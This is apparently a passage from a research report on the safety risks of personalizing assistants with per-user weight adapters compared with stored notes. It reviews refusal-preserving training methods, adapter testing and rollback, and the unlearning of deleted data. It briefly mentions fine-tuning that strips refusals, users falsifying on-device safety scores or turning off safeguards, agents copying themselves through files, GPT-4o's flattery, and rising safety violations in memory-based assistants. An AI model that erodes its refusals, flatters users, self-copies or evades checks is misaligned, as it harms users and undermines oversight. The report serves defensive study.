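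None of these experiments measured R(adapter) − R(notes) for an ordinary user. Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL experiment was well suited to measuring it, because private weight updates and the memory methods learned preferences equally fast. Testing both versions afterward on the same list of harmful requests would have shown which one had lost more of its safety training.

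## Safeguards for personal weight updates

An operator that trains an adapter for one user can protect the model's refusals of harmful requests by choosing the training examples, limiting how far the weights move, or testing and repairing the finished adapter. Researchers have mostly tested these safeguards on public datasets and in a single training run. A personal assistant would be trained repeatedly on one person's data, so even if a safeguard works for one update, the model might still comply with harmful requests more often after a year of updates.

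### Choosing what to train on

Removing harmful examples from Ruth's boiler quotes would change nothing, because there are none. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, filter harmless examples by how strongly each one pushes on the weights. For each example they calculate the size of the gradient:

G = ‖∇ℓ(W)‖

The method first drops examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, which leaves about 68%. It then trains on the remaining examples whose G is closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

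In a single-run test, researchers fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset of general instructions. Every version used the same number of examples, so the differences in compliance with harmful requests came from which examples the researchers picked.

| Model | Before | Largest gradients | Random choice | Middle gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
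| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

A compliance rate doesn't show how close a model is to losing more of its refusals. To estimate this, Bach and colleagues use a score called VISAGE. They shift the weights by various distances in 100 random directions, measure the harmful-compliance rate each time, and average how far it stays below 100%. If V(0) is the score before any fine-tuning and V(t) the score after round t, the drift is

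drift(t) = V(0) − V(t)

Qwen's score started at 78.5. Training on the middle gradients lowered it to 65.5, a drift of 13.0, and training on the largest gradients lowered it to 48.8, a drift of 29.7. Drift is always measured against the original model, so small losses accumulate across rounds.

The team then trained LoRA adapters on four datasets, one after another: Dolly, grade-school math, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. For these runs they report harmful-compliance rates instead of VISAGE. The table gives averages over the four rounds and three random seeds.

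| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random choice of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for departing from the original outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Middle gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Choosing the middle gradients made training take 1.5 times as long. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.9% on Qwen2.5 and from 54.2% to 58.1% on Qwen3, and stayed level on Llama. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, but accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the middle gradients.

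The order of the rounds also had a large effect, and an operator can't control the order of Ruth's requests. When Bach and colleagues put the same four datasets in two other orders, Llama's rate with the middle gradients was about 1% instead of 18.3%.

The filter would tend to discard the examples that show how blunt Ruth likes her answers to be. In a sample of Dolly, the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. Chat models tend to write long answers, so they assign low probability to very short ones, which produces large gradients. The accuracy scores wouldn't reveal the loss of Ruth's examples, because they don't measure style. An operator could use the filter and keep her preference for bluntness in a note.

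Bach and colleagues came closer than most to testing continual personalization, but their four large rounds on public datasets are very different from hundreds of small updates from one person.

### Limiting how far the weights move

The penalty in the table above is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p log(p / q), where p is now the base model's probability for each possible output and q is the updated model's. The operator adds it to the training loss:

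loss = (1 − β) × task loss + β × D

The number β sets how much weight the penalty gets. Suppose that a model has only two possible responses to a harmful request, refusing and complying, and that the base model refuses 95% of the time. If an update lowers this to 60%, then

D = 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.60) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.40) = 0.333

(Swapping p and q gives 0.556, and papers use both versions.) If the update lowers refusals only to 90%, D is 0.017, so a change one-seventh as large gets one-twentieth of the penalty.

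Small changes therefore receive very small penalties, which matters when an adapter changes every week. Suppose seven updates each lower the refusal rate by five percentage points, from 95% to 60% in total. If the operator measures each update against the previous version, the seven penalties add up to 0.060. The last version would have a penalty of 0.333 if measured against the original model, so the reference model should stay fixed.

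A fixed reference is not enough if the operator measures the penalty only on Ruth's own data. Her quotes never call for a refusal, so the penalty keeps the new quotes similar to the old ones and protects refusals only indirectly. This may be why the penalty helped so little in Bach and colleagues' four rounds.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, make the penalty stronger for risky examples. Their method, adaptive regularization, gives each batch a risk score s between 0 and 1 and sets

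β = 0.1 + 0.8s

Training puts 90% of the weight on learning the task when the data is harmless, and 90% on staying close to the original model when the data looks clearly harmful. The harm score can come from a judge model that evaluates the outputs or from a simple classifier run on the model's internal activity before it answers.

Adaptive regularization works well when harmful examples get into the training data. Goel and colleagues trained five models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 1% harmful examples mixed in. Ordinary fine-tuning produced harmful-compliance rates of 70% to 93%, while adaptive regularization kept them between 2.7% and 5%. It also lowered the models' win rate on general instructions by one to four percentage points.

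The benefit was smaller and less consistent on harmless data. The next table shows harmful compliance after training on grade-school math. The first-token constraint, from Qi, Panda and colleagues, keeps the opening of each answer close to the original.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | First-token constraint | Adaptive regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 29.0% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
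| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |

For the two Llama models, the simpler constraint achieved nearly all the improvement. Adaptive regularization also left all five models better at math than ordinary fine-tuning did. But four of the five were still worse at math than before fine-tuning, so the training was of doubtful value.

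The risk score is also likely to be too low for harm that a contented user might train into her adapter. Ruth's question about a cracked flue is not a harmful request, so the classifier would probably give it a low score, and the penalty would be weakest when she rewards dangerous advice. One of the team's tests shows a similar weakness. They trained models on 100 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent", and Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 16.0% of harmful requests, compared with 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. A judge that reads the outputs might do better with the flue if its instructions cover bad safety advice as well as criminal requests.

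The method needs the original model's outputs for comparison, and running both models roughly doubles the memory used in training. Saving the outputs in advance reduces memory use, but the saved file could exceed 70 gigabytes for 300 long examples. Goel and colleagues tested single training runs and did not keep updating the same adapter.

### A filter built into the adapter

A penalty discourages certain changes, whereas a fixed filter can block them. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, add such a filter to each adapter. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who built PLUME.) They run about 300 harmful requests with safe replies through the original model and find the 32 directions that best describe each layer's output. If the columns of U are those directions, the filter is

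C = I − UUᵀ

and the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. Suppose an output has only two numbers and the first is the safety-related direction. If the adapter tries to change the output by (0.3, 0.8), C reduces the change to (0, 0.8). Training adjusts A and B but never C, so the hundredth update faces the same limit as the first. That is an advantage over a penalty for continual use, at least in principle. However, changes in the remaining directions can still affect how later layers respond to a harmful request.

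After one pass of training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 23.7% of harmful requests with an ordinary rank-16 LoRA adapter and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 11.7% and 2.9%. In a separate test on common-sense questions, accuracy was 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with ordinary LoRA.

SaLoRA adapters take up twice the space of ordinary LoRA adapters because the operator also has to save their starting values. A million rank-16 adapters of the size considered earlier would need 67.2 terabytes instead of 33.6. The operator also has to calculate the starting values from each user's own data. When Li and colleagues used standard starting values instead, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on the common-sense questions.

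The test requests came from the same collection as the requests used to build the filter, which may have made the test easier. SaLoRA performed much worse in a later comparison by another team, *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026). That team trained Llama-3.2-3B on data containing 5% unsafe examples. The model complied with 60.6% of harmful requests with an ordinary LoRA adapter and 40.6% with a SaLoRA adapter. On Gemma-3-4B, the rate was slightly higher with SaLoRA than with ordinary LoRA. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' findings on harmless data, because the later team used unsafe training data and built the filter from only 64 safety examples. Neither team trained the same adapter in several rounds.

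### Repairing a finished adapter

CSULoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' own method, changes an adapter after training. It needs two versions of the model, one from before instruction and safety training and one from after. The difference between their weights shows which directions that training changed most:

V = W(safety-trained) − W(pretrained)

The method keeps the part of the adapter that lies within these directions and shrinks the rest. It treats a change that resembles safety training as probably safe. A weight matrix has both input and output directions, so CSULoRA divides the adapter into four parts: inside on both sides, inside on only one side (two parts), and outside on both. It multiplies each of the last three parts by

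1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E(part) / (E(inside) + 0.05 × E(total))

and E is a part's squared size. Suppose the four parts have squared sizes of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 8. The denominator is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. CSULoRA leaves the first part alone, reduces the two mixed parts to 75% of their size, and reduces the largest part to about 16%.

The results were striking. The usefulness score below measures how well a model follows detailed instructions.

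| Adapter | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: usefulness | Gemma-3-4B: harmful compliance | Gemma-3-4B: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA kept about 60% of Llama's gain in usefulness and all of Gemma's. SafeLoRA, an earlier method that also uses the difference V, worked on Gemma but failed on Llama, so success on one model is weak evidence that a method will work on another. RESTA adds a ready-made safety vector to the fine-tuned model. An operator could reuse one vector for every user, but in these tests RESTA left both models less useful than they were without an adapter.

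The test had several weaknesses. The researchers trained each model with only one random seed. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an answer that began "I can't help with that" and then gave harmful instructions would count as a refusal. They didn't try shrinking the whole adapter evenly, which might have restored some refusals by itself. V reflects everything the model learned after pretraining, including how to follow instructions, and the researchers call it only a proxy for safety.

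SaLoRA blocks changes along directions linked to safe replies, while CSULoRA preserves changes along directions that safety training used, so it isn't clear why both should work. They can both be right because SaLoRA measures those directions in outputs and CSULoRA measures them in weights. But neither set of results shows where a model's safety is stored.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues repaired each adapter once. An operator that updated Ruth's adapter every week would have to decide which version to keep training. If it trained the repaired version, each repair could shrink some of what the adapter had learned about her the week before. The operator could instead train the unrepaired version and give Ruth a repaired copy, but the unrepaired version might keep drifting.

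### Checking the weights or the answers

An operator could run a check that used only an adapter's weights without generating any answers. Simple versions, such as Springer and colleagues' overlap scores for LoRA adapters, have not been reliable. SPLoRA, another method in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' comparison, uses distances between weights to find and remove the layers most likely to harm safety. Compliance rates after its use were still 52.3% on Llama and 50.2% on Gemma.

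An operator could also train a classifier on the weights of adapters whose harmful-compliance rates it had already measured. The classifier could then predict a new adapter's rate in a fraction of a second. Its predictions would be less reliable for adapters unlike those it was trained on, and a user with unusual habits might produce such an adapter. The classifier would therefore be more useful for deciding which adapters to test first than for replacing the tests.

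A direct way to check an adapter is to attach it to the model and test it on the same list of requests every time, called a fixed reference set. For Ruth, the list should include harmful requests the model should refuse, harmless ones it should answer, and practical questions where a wrong answer could be dangerous, such as whether repairing a cracked flue can wait. The list should never be used as training data, because the adapter could then learn the answers to the test.

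Testing an adapter on a short list of harmful requests can easily miss a small change in its behavior. If Ruth's adapter went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to 3%, a list of 50 would produce an average of 0.5 harmful answers before the change and 1.5 after, and chance could easily hide the difference. With 300 requests, the averages would be three and nine, which are easier to tell apart. The operator can get an earlier warning by recording the probability the model assigns to a refusal's opening words, which can fall well before the answers change.

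### Monitoring and rollback

A safe result after one update doesn't guarantee a safe result after the next. Harmful-compliance rates varied widely in Bach and colleagues' experiments, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points for ordinary fine-tuning on Llama, which they attribute to differences between the four rounds. Ordinary skills can also drop sharply. After the medical round, Qwen3-4B's math accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 69.9% to 67.4% with the gradient filter. An operator that tested only once a year could not tell which update caused such a drop.

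The operator also has to choose what to compare each new version with. Suppose it accepts any adapter whose harmful-compliance rate is within two percentage points of last week's. An adapter that became one point worse every week would pass every test and be 20 points worse after 20 weeks. If the operator compared each version with the base model instead, the adapter would fail in the third week.

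If a version fails, the operator needs an earlier one to return to. OpenAI relied on a saved version when it rolled back GPT-4o. At 8.4 megabytes each, a year of weekly OPPU adapters would take 437 megabytes for one user and 437 terabytes for a million. To save space, an operator might keep only the last few weekly versions and one from each earlier month.

A rollback has to exclude the faulty training data as well as restore the earlier weights. Suppose a user named Ruth has an adapter that learned to excuse cracked flues because she had thanked the assistant for saying they could wait. Training the restored version on the same conversations would teach it the same thing again. The operator therefore needs a record of which data went into each version, so that it can leave out the faulty examples and retrain on the rest. Without this retraining, Ruth would also lose everything useful that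 her adapter had learned since the restored version. If no saved version passes the tests, the operator can remove the adapter and go back to the base model.

These steps follow from how adapters work, but their value for personal assistants depends on factors that single-run studies don't measure, such as how often false alarms would erase harmless preferences. The reference set also can't cover every topic a user might raise, so Ruth's adapter could pass every question about boilers and still produce bad advice about her sister's medication.

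### When training stays on the user's device

Training the adapter on Ruth's own machine, as Tan and colleagues suggest, would protect her messages from the company that runs her assistant. But if her questions and its answers stay on her device, the company wouldn't see that the assistant has begun to excuse cracked flues. The company could investigate a complaint only if she shared the conversation, and it couldn't compare her adapter with other people's to find a common fault.

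Some safeguards would still work. The company could ship the base model with a SaLoRA filter already calculated, and the device could select examples by gradient size, though this would slow training. Adaptive regularization with a large judge model would be much harder, since the judge in Goel and colleagues' tests had about 20 billion weights, far more than most of the models it supervised. CSULoRA needs information from the pretrained version of the model. A company may not want to release that version, but it could send only the directions it had calculated.

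The device could also run the reference set itself and report only a score. Ruth's conversations would stay private, and the company could recommend a rollback if the score got worse. But someone who controls the device can change the test, falsify the score or turn off the safeguards. This arrangement might therefore catch accidental damage but do little against a user who wanted to remove the model's refusals.

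Alternatively, the device could keep the messages and send only the adapter to the company, which could then run any test it liked. However, an adapter contains traces of its training data. Wigbels and colleagues' adapters, for example, contained traces of their owners' web pages. A company that inspected Ruth's adapter might learn something about what she had read or written.

In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send weight changes to a server, which averages them into a shared model. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, the server can read only the combined change, so the company can test the shared model normally but can't tell which device contributed a harmful change. Goel and colleagues note that harmful fine-tuning attacks have already spread to federated learning. If each device also keeps a private adapter, tests of the shared model don't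 cover the combination of model and adapter that each person uses.

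## Is personalization in the weights more dangerous?

Several researchers think so. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the risks of models that keep learning after release "much more severe" if the updates have no limit and nobody can read them. Its main example is updates to weights, as opposed to text. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Personalization Meets Safety* that user information in the weights becomes "harder to isolate, control, or remove". Williams and colleagues, who trained models on simulated users' ratings, expected private adapters to make manipulation worse.

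Others judge the risk by something other than whether the weights change. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that any learning that outlasts a session can change how a model behaves. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, recommend putting personal data in a private adapter because an operator can delete it.

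They partly disagree because "dangerous" can mean four things. Ruth's assistant might give harmful answers more often. Its worst answer might be worse. Its mistakes might go unnoticed for longer, or they might be harder to undo. A rough sum for one assistant is

total harm = r × s × d + L

where r is the number of harmful answers a month, s is the average harm each one does, d is the number of months until someone notices and fixes the problem, and L is the harm that remains after the fix. Suppose that notes cause three harmful answers a month for two months, and that an adapter causes one a month for a year. If the answers are equally harmful, the adapter does twice as much damage (12 answers against six) with a third of the error rate. The numbers are invented, but they show why harmful-compliance rates can't settle the matter. The average s can also hide the worst case, such as one leaking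 flue among a dozen wrong part numbers.

The argument against weights has five premises, and each is open to an objection.

### Notes leave the safety-trained weights intact

Training an adapter can make a model refuse less often, even when the training data is harmless. Storing a note about the user doesn't carry this risk of changing the weights that produce refusals, so they stay as the developer tested them.

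An operator that stores the adapter separately still has the original weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes an adapter that can be removed to restore the original computation. But keeping the original weights doesn't protect Ruth while the adapter is in use, so the fair comparison is between how the two assistants respond to her.

On that comparison, notes can weaken refusals too, as the PS-Bench results showed.

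Notes can also make an assistant safer. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which personal context improved safety scores by 43.2%. If Ruth's assistant has a note that her sister takes blood thinners, it can warn against a common painkiller that is fine for most people.

The case that personalization in the weights is more dangerous is stronger for the worst case. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* separates bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Fine-tuning on harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. Planted backstories made newer models comply far less often, though the tests also differed. Fixed weights limit what a note can do, but the limit may be high, since text in the prompt alone made most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers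 misaligned in one test.

### A weight change reaches every answer

An adapted layer computes Wx + BAx for every token, so the adapter is active whether Ruth asks about a boiler or her sister's medication. A stored note affects the answer only when the software loads it into the prompt.

Suppose Ruth asks 1,000 questions and one of her notes is misleading. If the memory search loads that note for 30 of the questions, the note can directly affect at most 30 answers, while a fault in her adapter could affect all 1,000. But some systems put a short profile in front of every question, and a misleading line there would also be loaded for all 1,000.

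A search can also load a note where it doesn't belong. For example, a note about Ruth's impatience with her own boiler could lead the model to shorten a customer's pressure test. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in both retrieval and adapters. Retrieved notes and profiles may carry topics or wording from one subject into another. Adapters may mix a person's lasting habits with the setting in which the model saw them, so an adapter trained on Ruth's quotes could treat "blunt with customers about prices" as "blunt with everyone about everything".

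An adapter can be applied to every question without changing every answer. If a question has little in common with anything the adapter learned to respond to, the adapter's output, BAx, may be close to zero and the answer may stay the same. Only tests on unrelated subjects can show how often that happens.

An operator could also detach the adapter for questions about medicine or gas safety and let the base model answer them. The operator would then need software that recognizes such questions, including one about a cracked flue in the middle of a request for a quote. Memory systems already have a similar selection problem.

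### People can read notes but not adapters

If a model stores what it learns as text, a person or another model can search the file for worrying changes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a filter can then check what the model kept as well as what it saw. An adapter file contains only numbers, though the post says researchers may find ways to interpret weight updates.

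However, a reviewer can't tell what effect a note will have just by reading it. Notes about impatience made models choose worse settings for work tools, yet no reviewer would worry about a note like "Ruth prefers speed." To find out what a note does, the reviewer has to run the model with and without it, which is also how one tests an adapter.

Several notes together can also reveal something that no single note does. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that hinted at them. (This is not the Zhang team that built MemGate.) For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and dinner records might name the owner's spouse. The model worked out none of the secrets from the single most informative message, but 96–99% of them from the messages together. A reviewer who approved notes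 one line at a time would miss what they reveal in combination. *MemCut* studied secrets, but harmless-looking notes could presumably lead to bad advice in the same way.

Mistakes that the software writes down in plain words are easier to find in notes than in adapters. If Ruth's file contains the line "cracked flues can wait", she can spot it and delete it. A company with a million users and 200 notes each would have 200 million notes, too many for people to read, but it could search them all for advice about flues in an afternoon. To find the same mistake in adapters, someone would have to think of testing each one with questions about flues.

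This mainly affects d, the time until someone notices. It doesn't show that adapters produce more harmful answers.

### Updates accumulate

If the service trains Ruth's adapter every week, starting from the previous week's version, a fault from March is still there in April and may influence the answers used to train the next update. After 50 updates, the adapter could be very different from anything the developer tested.

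Herd argues that stored memories pose the same risk as weight updates. A model with memory accumulates beliefs and behaviors, and these may change how well it follows its developer's intentions even though its weights stay fixed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found evidence for this in office assistants, which committed safety violations more often as their memories grew.

An operator can stop an adapter from drifting in this way by discarding it and training a new one from the base model. With ψ for the update procedure and H(t) for Ruth's history up to week t, the two policies are

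continued: φ(t) = ψ(φ(t−1), messages from week t)

fresh: φ(t) = ψ(0, H(t))

Under the fresh policy, week 50's adapter is one training run away from the base model instead of 50. Each of OPPU's adapters took between seven seconds and seven minutes to train, so an operator could occasionally retrain one from the base model. Software can similarly rebuild notes from the original conversations.

But this only works if the company or Ruth's own device keeps all of her messages. As with a rollback, the operator has to leave out faulty data, or the new adapter will learn the same mistakes. Her history also grows every week, so each new adapter takes more training steps than the last unless the operator sets a limit.

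Whether changes accumulate therefore depends on how an operator updates the assistant, and they can accumulate in either kind of storage. The concern in the forum post about unlimited drift applies best to an adapter that a service keeps updating and never resets.

### Each user gets an untested model

Developers normally train a model, evaluate it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that training and release become a single continuing process when a model learns while serving users. Stephanie Chan says in the ICML talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single base model that doesn't change. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, some alignment research also assumes frozen weights.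 Gabe Goodhart of IBM worries that models that keep learning after release could behave differently for different users, but he also said that careful deployment could lead to "genuinely personalized models".

An operator with a million adapters can't test them all thoroughly, but it can test a random sample. Suppose it picks 3,000 at random and finds that none is unsafe. If the true share of unsafe adapters is p, the chance of that result is

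(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The chance falls to 5% when p is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. The operator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of the adapters are unsafe. A million adapters could still include about 1,000 unsafe ones, and the operator couldn't tell from the test which users had them.

| Result of the test | Upper limit on unsafe adapters in a million (95% confidence) |
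|---|---|
| 3,000 tested, none unsafe | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 tested, one unsafe | About 1,600 |
| 3,000 tested, none found, but the test misses half of unsafe adapters | About 2,000 |
| 30,000 tested, none unsafe | About 100 |

With 300 requests per adapter, testing 3,000 adapters produces 900,000 answers to judge, and testing 30,000 produces nine million. The results also go out of date when the adapters change, so if every adapter trains weekly, the operator would need to test a new sample each week to keep the same assurance.

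The same calculation applies to a million sets of notes, because each set is also a configuration the developer never tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* concedes that months of memory would make testing much harder. Testers may be able to write a fake memory as large as a real one, but they would struggle to imitate the sequence of events that produced it.

Notes still take less work to investigate. A tester can attach any set of notes to the released model, remove one line and see whether the answer changes. To check whether a particular message caused a fault in an adapter, the tester may have to retrain the adapter without that message. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which summarizes the series the post belongs to, suggests limiting agents to text updates because of such differences, but warns that these agents "might be outcompeted".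 It also says there is a strong case that some kinds of learning require weight changes.

### Removing an adapter and removing a fact

Whether an operator can undo harm depends on how much of the personalization it wants to remove. Deleting Ruth's whole adapter is simple and restores the base model exactly.

Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach of Microsoft AI built a system that relies on this fact. Each user has a folder of about two to five megabytes containing a small adapter and other personal settings. None of the user's data enters the shared weights, so deleting the folder removes that person's influence on the model.

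Schneider and colleagues checked this by comparing the word frequencies in the model's answers without the folder with those in saved answers from an unpersonalized model. The difference was within twice the variation they expected from random sampling in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for another. When the limit was the expected variation itself, only 24% and 17% of cases passed, and when it was three times that variation, 97% and 99% did. They attribute the failures to randomness in the answers. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so the failures don't suggest that traces of the user remained. The guarantee comes from the design, and the test mainly checks that the software loads the right files.

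But removing Ruth's adapter also removes everything useful it had learned. It doesn't take back the quotes she sent while using it, or delete notes the assistant wrote under its influence. And if the operator also used her history to train shared parts of the model, as PLUME and similar methods allow, deleting the part private to her doesn't change the shared ones.

Removing one fact from an adapter is harder, since no particular weight holds it. The field of machine unlearning tries to do this. *U-CAN* (2026) describes the ideal result as the model that would have come from training on only the remaining data, and notes that retraining for every request is often impractical. It is impractical for an adapter trained on thousands of people, but retraining Ruth's own adapter without one message would take seconds or minutes, if someone still has the other messages.

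Other exact methods save computation by dividing the data in advance. *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes methods that train separate adapters on separate portions, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes training a different layer's adapter on each successive slice of the data, with each adapter building on the earlier ones. If Ruth's history had six monthly slices and she wanted to delete a message from the third, the operator would switch off the adapters trained on months three to six. This would require no retraining, but the model would lose what it had learned from those four months.

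Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished weights until the model stops producing the fact. This can fail when an operator later compresses the model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.3, which erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that quantization can restore 80% or more of the "forgotten" knowledge. Wang, Deng and colleagues also note that compression damages forgetting more than the model's general usefulness (*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, 2026).

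### Deleted notes can survive elsewhere

A note may survive deletion because the assistant has copied it, even though it looks much easier to delete than information in the weights. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) put a secret code in a model's memory, had the software build a summary, and then deleted the original message. A single question recovered the code from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases, and never when the memory had not contained the code. In another test, no complete copy survived, but the parts of the code and a public rule for joining them did. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

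The summaries in the main test were word-for-word copies of the stored messages, so the result is weak evidence of how often a looser summary would preserve a secret. When the software deleted every summary that drew on the message containing the secret and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, Saleh and colleagues observed no further recovery in the settings they tested. This fix requires a complete record of which messages went into which summary. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, many memory systems only give old records a lower priority, or delete the record the user can see and leave its copies in place.

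Even a complete record can't help when other messages imply the fact. Zhang and colleagues found that after the software deleted the message stating a secret and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining hints could still work out 85–99% of the secrets in *MemCut*. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, the rate was still 39–76%, although deleting the right five would always have been enough. The assistants' own searches recovered far fewer secrets, so an assistant could seem to have forgotten something that its memory still contained enough to reveal.

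The team planted these hints, and most personal facts would probably leave fewer. But adapters have the same problem. If the operator retrains Ruth's adapter without the message that states the secret, the hints are still in her training data.

Luo and colleagues' remark that information in the weights is harder to remove is therefore right about a single fact, at least when the software keeps track of its notes, but not about a separate adapter as a whole. If an operator discovered something badly wrong with Ruth's assistant, it could detach her adapter instantly, but might need longer to find every note that repeated the error.

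### Private and shared updates

Deletion is much harder when many people train the same weights. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studied this with simulated robots. Three scripted users took turns correcting a robot, which trained on their corrections after each session. The researchers then tried to remove one user's influence and recover the robot that would have existed if that user had never taken part. They could compute this target by rerunning the whole simulation without that user.

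When users corrected the robot by taking over its controls, repeating the other users' training sessions in their original order came as close to this goal as random variation allowed. Mixing the same corrections together and retraining in one pass did not, because the order of training had affected the result. A company that deleted Ruth's data and retrained a shared model on the rest in one pass might therefore get a different model from the one it would have had without her.

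No method worked fully when users only nudged the robot. The recorded action was then

a = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

At α = 0.3, 70% of each correction was what the robot was already going to do, including habits it had learned from the removed user. Something similar could happen with text. Suppose Ruth teaches a shared assistant to write curt quotes, and a colleague edits a third of one and approves it. The approved quote becomes the colleague's data, but most of it still reflects Ruth's influence, and deleting her messages doesn't remove that influence.

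Continuing training without the user only partly removed that user's influence. When all the remaining users opposed one of the removed user's habits, the habit shrank to 15% of its original strength and stayed there, because training still reused that person's old corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced it to 2%. The experiments used simple tasks, small networks and artificial users, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

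A private adapter avoids this mixing because only Ruth's data trains it. It also limits how many people one bad update can hurt. Suppose a company has a million users and each update has a 1% chance of causing harm. A shared update has a 1% chance of harming all of them and otherwise harms nobody, while a million private updates, one per user, would harm about 10,000 people. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000 in both cases.

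The company can test one shared update far more thoroughly than it can test every user's adapter, and users will probably notice quickly if the shared update goes wrong. Failures in individual users' adapters would attract less attention than GPT-4o's flattery did. Many adapters might also fail together, because the company would train them all with the same software and base model, and perhaps the same automated judge of users' reactions.

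| What changes | Whom a fault reaches | What an operator has to remove |
|---|---|---|
| One user's notes | That user | The note and anything based on it |
| Notes that many assistants share | Everyone whose assistant reads them | The note, its copies and anything based on them |
| One user's adapter | That user | The adapter |
| Shared weights | Every user | The update, along with later training that built on it |

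Whether a change is shared may therefore matter more than whether it is stored as text or in weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is particularly concerned about unreadable memories shared by many copies of a model, because one copy's bad values could spread to the others. It also gives an example in which text is worse. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent can copy itself by copying them, without anyone having to steal its weights. A private adapter isn't much harder to copy, though. Schneider and colleagues warn that someone who stole a user's folder could load it into their own copy of an open base model.

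### Two assistants that behaved identically for a year

Suppose Ruth asked two assistants the same ten questions a day for a year and got identical, harmless answers from both. One was the base model with notes, and the other had an adapter and no notes.

So far, neither assistant has been more dangerous than the other, so any claim that the adapter is more dangerous must be about what could happen next. The year's record gives some reassurance about that. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 adapters, 3,650 questions without a harmful answer put the rate of harmful answers below about 0.08% for both assistants, with 95% confidence. But this holds only if the next questions resemble a random draw from the same kind of questions. If Ruth has never asked about her sister's medication, the record gives almost no evidence of how either assistant would answer a question about it.

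The two assistants could then give different answers. If the memory search found nothing relevant, the assistant with notes would answer as the base model does. The other would still use its adapter, which might change nothing or make the answer too brief to include a warning. If the search loaded the note about Ruth's love of speed, the assistant with notes could leave out the warning.

They could also diverge after the next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that to certify a model, testers must examine not only its inputs and outputs but also its weights, the rule for updating it or its behavior after an update. They report that ordinary tests can miss more misalignment in larger models. A year of good answers from Ruth's adapter therefore can't guarantee that it will still be safe after one more training step. The operator could train a copy, test it and release it only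 if it passed. The operator could test a new note the same way, and would know exactly which words had been added.

Switching to a new base model would also affect the two assistants differently. The company could give Ruth's notes to the new model immediately, although they might affect its responses differently. The company would have to retrain her adapter, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with. Both assistants would then need new tests, and the previous year's record would be less informative.

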